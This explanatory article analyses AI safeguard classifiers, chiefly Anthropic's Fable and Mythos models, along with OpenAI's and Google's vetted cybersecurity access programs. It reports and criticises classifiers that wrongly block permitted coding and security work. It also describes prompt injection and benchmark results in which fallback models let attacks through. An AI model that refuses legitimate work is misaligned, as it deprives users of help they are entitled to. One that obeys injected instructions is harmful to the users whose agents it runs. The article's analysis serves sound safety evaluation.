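If 90% of the old blocks were wrongful, a 60% fall in wrongful blocks alone would reduce the total by 54%. Total blocks and wrongful blocks could both have fallen by 60% if almost every old block was wrongful, if correct blocks also fell, or if Anthropic measured the two on different traffic. The first explanation is quite plausible for a coding tool, where few users are attackers. The new policy on source code would also have removed some blocks that used to count as correct.

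Axios reported in September that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions on Fable 5.1. This is almost certainly the August improvement reported again, because Anthropic says it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Counting it as a second 85% fall would imply that only about 2% of the original blocks remain.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so comparing their benchmark scores can also show how much wrongful blocks reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened. paddo points out that none of the tasks involve cybersecurity, so those interventions were presumably all mistakes.

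The gap amounts to about three tasks. With a standard error of about two points for each model, it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Anthropic says the interventions came from "earlier, less precise" safeguards, which suggests the gap would be smaller with the classifiers users got.

### When a block makes the user less safe

A wrongful block can also create a security risk, because the model that takes over may be easier to attack. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an innocent user's AI agent reads, and the agent may follow them.

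Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's resistance to prompt injection with the production safeguards switched on. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, 23% of Fable 5.1's runs fell back to another model, compared with 60% for Fable 5. This relative drop of about 62% is close to the figure Anthropic gave for users. But when a Gray Swan attacker targeted coding tasks, the share of requests that Opus 4.8 answered fell only from 99% to 95%. The effect of the same update can therefore vary widely between kinds of traffic.

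In a test with a stronger attacker, the safeguards passed 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack came through that model's answers. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. In a test of agents that operate a computer, 21 of 29 successful attacks worked on a fallback model, usually Opus 4.8.

paddo concludes that the safeguard has become the weakest part of the system. This may go too far, because the classifier passes on the requests that look most dangerous, and those might have been harder for Fable 5.1 to resist as well. Giving both models the same requests would settle the question. Still, Anthropic itself found that Fable 5.1 with fallback behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, since the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Reducing wrongful blocks may therefore make legitimate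 users safer, provided the classifier doesn't also miss more harm.

### Fable 5.2

Blocked requests fell sharply again in November with Fable 5.2. Pogorelec reports that it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's Claude.ai chat service, Claude Code and Cowork. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

If all the blocks were in these two subjects, the three percentages imply how many each one had. Let x be cybersecurity's share of Fable 5.1's blocks. Then

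60x + 40(1 − x) = 55

which gives x = 0.75. Of every 100 blocks on Fable 5.1, about 75 would have been in cybersecurity and 25 in biology. On Fable 5.2 these fall to about 30 and 15, so biology's share of the blocks rises from a quarter to a third. The inputs are rounded, so the true shares could differ by ten percentage points or so.

The reductions from successive updates can be combined only roughly, because Anthropic counted interventions per session in one case and blocks in another, and the mix of products and users probably also changed. Multiplied together, two falls of 60% would leave 16% of Fable 5's cybersecurity blocks, and falls of 85% and 40% would leave 9% of its biology blocks.

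Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5.

For scientific work outside those areas, the safeguards now seem to reduce performance only slightly. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific research by agents. This 0.7-point gap isn't directly comparable with the earlier 5.1-point gap because the benchmarks are different.

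Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, the fall in blocks would largely be a real improvement, because narrowing the margin would normally make the safeguards easier to get past.

### What a 55% fall can hide

Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them correctly, and the new one blocks 450 on the same traffic. The table shows three possible explanations for the drop.

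| | Total blocks | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Fall in wrongful blocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old classifier | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | – |
| New, keeps every correct block | 450 | 100 | 350 | 61% |
| New, loses half the correct blocks | 450 | 50 | 400 | 56% |
| New, loses all the correct blocks | 450 | 0 | 450 | 50% |

A classifier that had kept every correct block and one that had lost them all would both produce the same headline. In general, if d is the fall in total blocks, s the share of old blocks that were correct, and l the share of those correct blocks that the new classifier loses, then

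fall in wrongful blocks = (d − s × l) ÷ (1 − s)

The lower the old classifier's precision, the less we can learn from the total about how many correct blocks the new classifier kept. With only 1% of the old blocks correct, wrongful blocks would have fallen by 55.6% if the new classifier kept every correct block and by 54.5% if it lost them all. A company's situation is probably closer to this, because harmful requests are rare in real traffic.

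The number of blocks can also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic's classifiers check the model's answers as well as the user's requests, so a new model that writes more cautious answers may trigger them less often. The number could also rise if security engineers return because they hear that the safeguards have improved, even though each engineer is blocked less often.

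### Comparing the old and new classifiers directly

The simplest remedy is to run both classifiers on the same requests and review the ones they classify differently. In the example, a developer would review the 550 requests that the old classifier blocked and the new one allowed. If a random sample of 300 contained nothing harmful, the rule of three would put the harmful share below about 1% of the 550, so the new classifier would have lost at most about six of the 100 correct blocks.

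The developer should also look for requests that only the new classifier blocks. A net fall of 550 blocked requests could consist of 600 newly allowed and 50 newly blocked, and the 50 might include a kind of legitimate work that users could do before the update.

If the policy has changed, the developer should score the original and retrained classifiers under both the old and new rules. For Fable 5.1, for example, this would separate the blocks that disappeared because Anthropic now allows users to look for flaws in source code from those that disappeared because the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

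Ordinary traffic contains few skilled attacks, so a review of real requests could miss a loss of robustness. A test with undisguised harmful requests could miss it too, because a classifier with a narrower margin may still block all of them. The developer therefore also has to run the same adaptive attacks against both versions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The test also needs many attempts. Suppose an attacker succeeds 5% of the time against the old safeguards and 10% against the new ones. A tester would need about 430 independent attempts against each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 attempts each, the two versions could easily look equally robust.

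## Looser safeguards for verified professionals

Retraining a classifier can't help it distinguish an attacker from a penetration tester when both send the same request for an exploit. Verified access adds information that the text lacks, because a company vets users before giving them looser safeguards. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI holds that access to cyber tools should depend on who is using the system, how they use it and any other signs of trust.

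### What vetting does to the base rate

Suppose 1 in 50 public requests for exploit work is malicious, but only 1 in 5,000 from vetted users. If allowing a malicious request is about 1,000 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, blocking does less harm than allowing when more than about 1 in 1,000 requests are malicious. The developer should then block the public requests and allow the vetted ones, even if the wording is identical. The table shows the harm for 5,000 requests from each group, in units of one wrongful block.

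| Sender | Malicious requests | Cost of blocking all | Cost of allowing all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public | 100 | 4,900 | About 100,000 |
| Vetted users | 1 | 4,999 | About 1,000 |

Vetting has to be very selective to produce such a difference. Its effect is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning malicious requests divided by legitimate ones:

odds after vetting = odds before vetting × (share of malicious requests admitted ÷ share of legitimate requests admitted)

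If the company admits the senders of 80% of the legitimate requests and 5% of the malicious ones, about 1 in 785 of the admitted requests is malicious. That is still above the threshold. Reaching 1 in 5,000 means keeping out more than 99% of the malicious requests instead of 95%. Some of these are kept out without any review, because many criminals won't apply to a program that asks for their passport.

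A company that also gives vetted users a more capable model increases the harm from each malicious request it fails to block. If that harm rises tenfold, the threshold falls to 1 malicious request in 10,000, and a group with 1 in 5,000 is no longer safe enough for looser safeguards. This is a good reason to have several levels of access, with stricter vetting for more dangerous work. The text of a request still matters, since a vetted user who asks for ransomware is much more likely to be malicious than one who asks for help with a log.

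These rates are invented. No company appears to have published the share of malicious requests among its vetted users.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). By June, Anthropic was expanding the project to about 200 partners (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). The original Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Project Glasswing and loosened the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models.

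On October 6, 2026, Anthropic combined the two into an expanded program with three tiers. Members of every tier can use the Mythos models, which lack the public Fable models' strict cyber safeguards.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens up | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits, building attack tools | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
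| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The Red Team tier allows work that Anthropic's policy deliberately blocks for the general public. Much of the work covered by the Defense tier, such as analyzing logs after an attack and taking malware apart, already counts as benign use under the July policy. For defenders, joining this tier is partly a way to avoid being blocked by the classifier by mistake.

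In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request that states a malicious purpose. Anthropic's September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), also excluded mass data theft and command-and-control infrastructure, the servers that attackers use to direct hacked machines. The October list doesn't name either, though it isn't exhaustive. Anthropic warns vetted users to still expect some wrongful blocks.

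The program leaves the biology safeguards as they are, and biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program. The same arithmetic applies there, but a miss may do far more harm. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, even a group in which 1 request in 5,000 is malicious is far above the threshold, so biologists would need stricter vetting than penetration testers to get comparable freedom.

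### What applicants have to provide

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic also asks for independently verifiable evidence. A testing firm can point to an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalog for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

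Account security rules get stricter with each tier. Defense users need multi-factor authentication, and the keys that let their software call the model must expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, they will need phishing-resistant authentication and will have to stop using long-lived keys. Red Team organizations must also attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and limit outgoing network traffic.

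Anthropic requires data retention so it can look for misuse, and by default people may review conversations that its automated systems flag. Customers who already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Access covers only the applicant's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients.

In October Anthropic aimed to answer all applications within seven business days. By early December the target for the Defense tier had dropped to two days, but Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier is given that tier while the review continues, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic doesn't appear to publish a rejection rate, but an earlier version of its guidance said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

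### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher levels for people willing to provide more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, a much larger group than Glasswing's at the time.

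The program now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and investigating incidents, and Red covers simulated attacks and the tools for them. These levels are similar to Anthropic's Defense and Red Team. Individual researchers can join OpenAI's early testing of GPT-6 Astra through Daybreak Blue.

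OpenAI's program adjusts classifiers and also offers models specially trained to have stronger security skills and refuse fewer dual-use requests. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests in a company test, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is similar to the one between vetted and default access to Astra.

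The newest of these models go to even fewer people. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers before opening it to the rest. In December, it announced GPT-6.2 Cyber for qualifying customers but gave no date for wider release, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026).

TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) reports that Daybreak Red organizations must use single sign-on and multi-factor authentication. OpenAI also makes an applicant's answers and attestations part of the contract, which gives it grounds to act against applicants who lie.

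Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced it in September as limited access for governments and trusted partners. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google began giving selected defenders the model without cyber guardrails in October. Google therefore seems to admit a narrower group than Anthropic and OpenAI do, and to restrict its members less. A lone bug hunter who could join Anthropic's Defense tier would probably not count as a trusted partner. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published waiting times or rejection rates.

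### A product instead of open access

A company can also offer the capability inside a product that limits what customers can ask for. Anthropic sells enterprise customers Claude Security, which examines source code, checks whether suspected flaws are exploitable, ranks them and proposes patches (Anthropic, *Defense at the pace threats now demand*). Customers get a list of problems and repairs without needing unrestricted use of a model that writes exploits. Codex Security, part of OpenAI's *Daybreak*, likewise investigates, confirms and helps repair flaws.

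Anthropic's rules for outside companies show how such supervision can work. In a managed service, a security firm's staff use Claude on a client's systems, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for both, though constrained products are limited to defensive work. It doesn't yet accept products in which customers write their own prompts.

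A product of this kind reduces the harm from a miss, because an attacker who gets an account can't easily steer the model toward an attack. But a report of an unpatched flaw is useful to an attacker even without an exploit, so the provider still has to check that customers own the code they submit. A fixed product is also less useful in an emergency, since a code scanner couldn't have reconstructed the break-in at Hugging Face.

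### Small firms and individuals

*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts but leaves out the volunteers who maintain the open-source code those companies depend on. Those maintainers may then have to deal with flaws that other people find using AI tools the maintainers don't have.

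The objection was stronger in the spring, when Anthropic offered Mythos mainly to large organizations. Individual maintainers and bug hunters can now apply for the Defense tier with an ordinary paid plan. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for defenders of essential services.

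These measures help with defensive work much more than with offensive testing. An independent penetration tester can't join the Red Team tier as an individual. A one-person firm can apply, and a CVE credit in its own name may be enough evidence, but it still has to meet security requirements written for larger organizations. Free scans also give maintainers more flaws to fix, and a volunteer may need help with repairs more than another list of flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that flaws have become easier to find but cyber risk hasn't fallen enough. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

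### Identity papers and retained data

In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer ./techtipsy describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude found one with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over a passport and losing any exemption from data retention, and instead used the open model GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

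Anthropic has partly addressed these problems by shortening the wait and letting some customers keep their exemption. Its *Identity verification on Claude* states that a contractor, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, that Anthropic doesn't copy the images, and that the contract lets Persona use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. These limits reduce the ways the two companies might misuse the data. But the data could still be stolen from Persona, and a person can't change their face after a leak as they would a password.

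The retained conversations may be more sensitive than the passport. A penetration tester's prompts can describe exactly how to break into a client's systems, and the client may have forbidden the tester to share this. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage that they control, which would help large customers most. But without any records, the company would have trouble noticing if a vetted user started attacking strangers. Asking for a passport and retaining conversations is reasonable for someone who wants to write exploits, though it is much harder to justify for an engineer repairing their own product, work that Anthropic says shouldn't require verification.

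### Who counts as a defender

Anthropic decides who gets access and can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion. Besides an applicant's honesty, it considers the legal environment in which an organization operates, including the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the Specialized tier. An electric utility outside the US might reasonably worry about depending on that decision.

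Anthropic also has a commercial conflict of interest. A security company needs its approval to sell a scanner built on Mythos, and Anthropic sells a competing product. Its published rules contain no evidence that it favors its own product, but a rejected competitor would have reason to suspect favoritism.

Someone has to make these decisions, and the developer can at least see how people use its model. Anthropic also relies partly on outside judgments, such as professional accreditations and security certificates, which makes its decisions less arbitrary. An independent appeals body would answer the objection better, because it could review disputed rejections without taking over routine applications, most of which are probably straightforward.

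### Stolen and misused accounts

A company that vets its users knows who opened an account, but a thief may be using it. Suppose 1,000 vetted accounts each send 1,000 requests a month, all legitimate. A thief takes over one of them and uses software to send 5,000 malicious requests that month. About 1 in 200 requests from the vetted group is now malicious, far above the earlier threshold of 1 in 1,000. If the company shuts the account within a day, the thief sends only about 170 malicious requests, or about 1 in 6,000 of the group's monthly total.

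A single theft can therefore undo the benefit of vetting if nobody notices it. This risk justifies many of the requirements applicants find burdensome, including short-lived keys, limits on users and monitoring. The potential harm is also large. Shao reports that researchers in OpenAI's tests used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software on many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

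Even after an honest organization is verified, an employee might use its access for a private attack, or a client might lie about owning the system it wants tested. Anthropic has in-house teams confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, but for many of its conditions it relies on the organization's word. However, bans work better on verified users than on public accounts, because someone who loses verified access would need another identity or company to return.

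### Whether vetting weakens the pressure to fix false positives

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* presented vetted access as an interim measure, because nobody had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of such a model. The risk is that the interim measure becomes permanent. Security professionals are the first to notice wrongful blocks and the most effective at complaining about them. Once they have their own access, the developer loses its best-informed critics and can tell anyone else who complains to apply for the same access.

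Vetting also changes the mix of requests from the public. In the earlier example, the public sent 4,900 legitimate requests and 100 malicious ones. If vetting moves 80% of the legitimate requests and almost none of the malicious ones out of this group, 980 legitimate requests and about 99 malicious ones remain. The malicious share rises from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 11. Under the cost-based rule, the developer then has a stronger reason to block exploit work for the public, and the people it wrongly blocks are those who couldn't or wouldn't apply for vetting. The average rate of wrongful blocks may fall even if the classifier hasn't improved, as it does when frustrated users leave.

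So far, Anthropic has kept improving the public safeguards. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that these safeguards block most cyber work and promises to keep reducing false positives for secure coding. Blocks fell sharply again when Fable 5.2 was released a month later. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to stop interrupting ordinary programmers, because they are a large group of customers, few of them will apply for a security program, and they can switch to a competitor.

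The incentive is weaker for work that looks more like an attack, such as exploit writing, because a company can send professionals to the Red Team tier instead of finding a way to allow some of that work publicly. This may be right for exploits, since intent is often unclear from the text, but it is a poor result for log and malware analysis, which Anthropic's own policy classes as benign. In the long run, defenders shouldn't need a passport check for these tasks, and the number who join the Defense tier to do them would help measure how many wrongful blocks remain.
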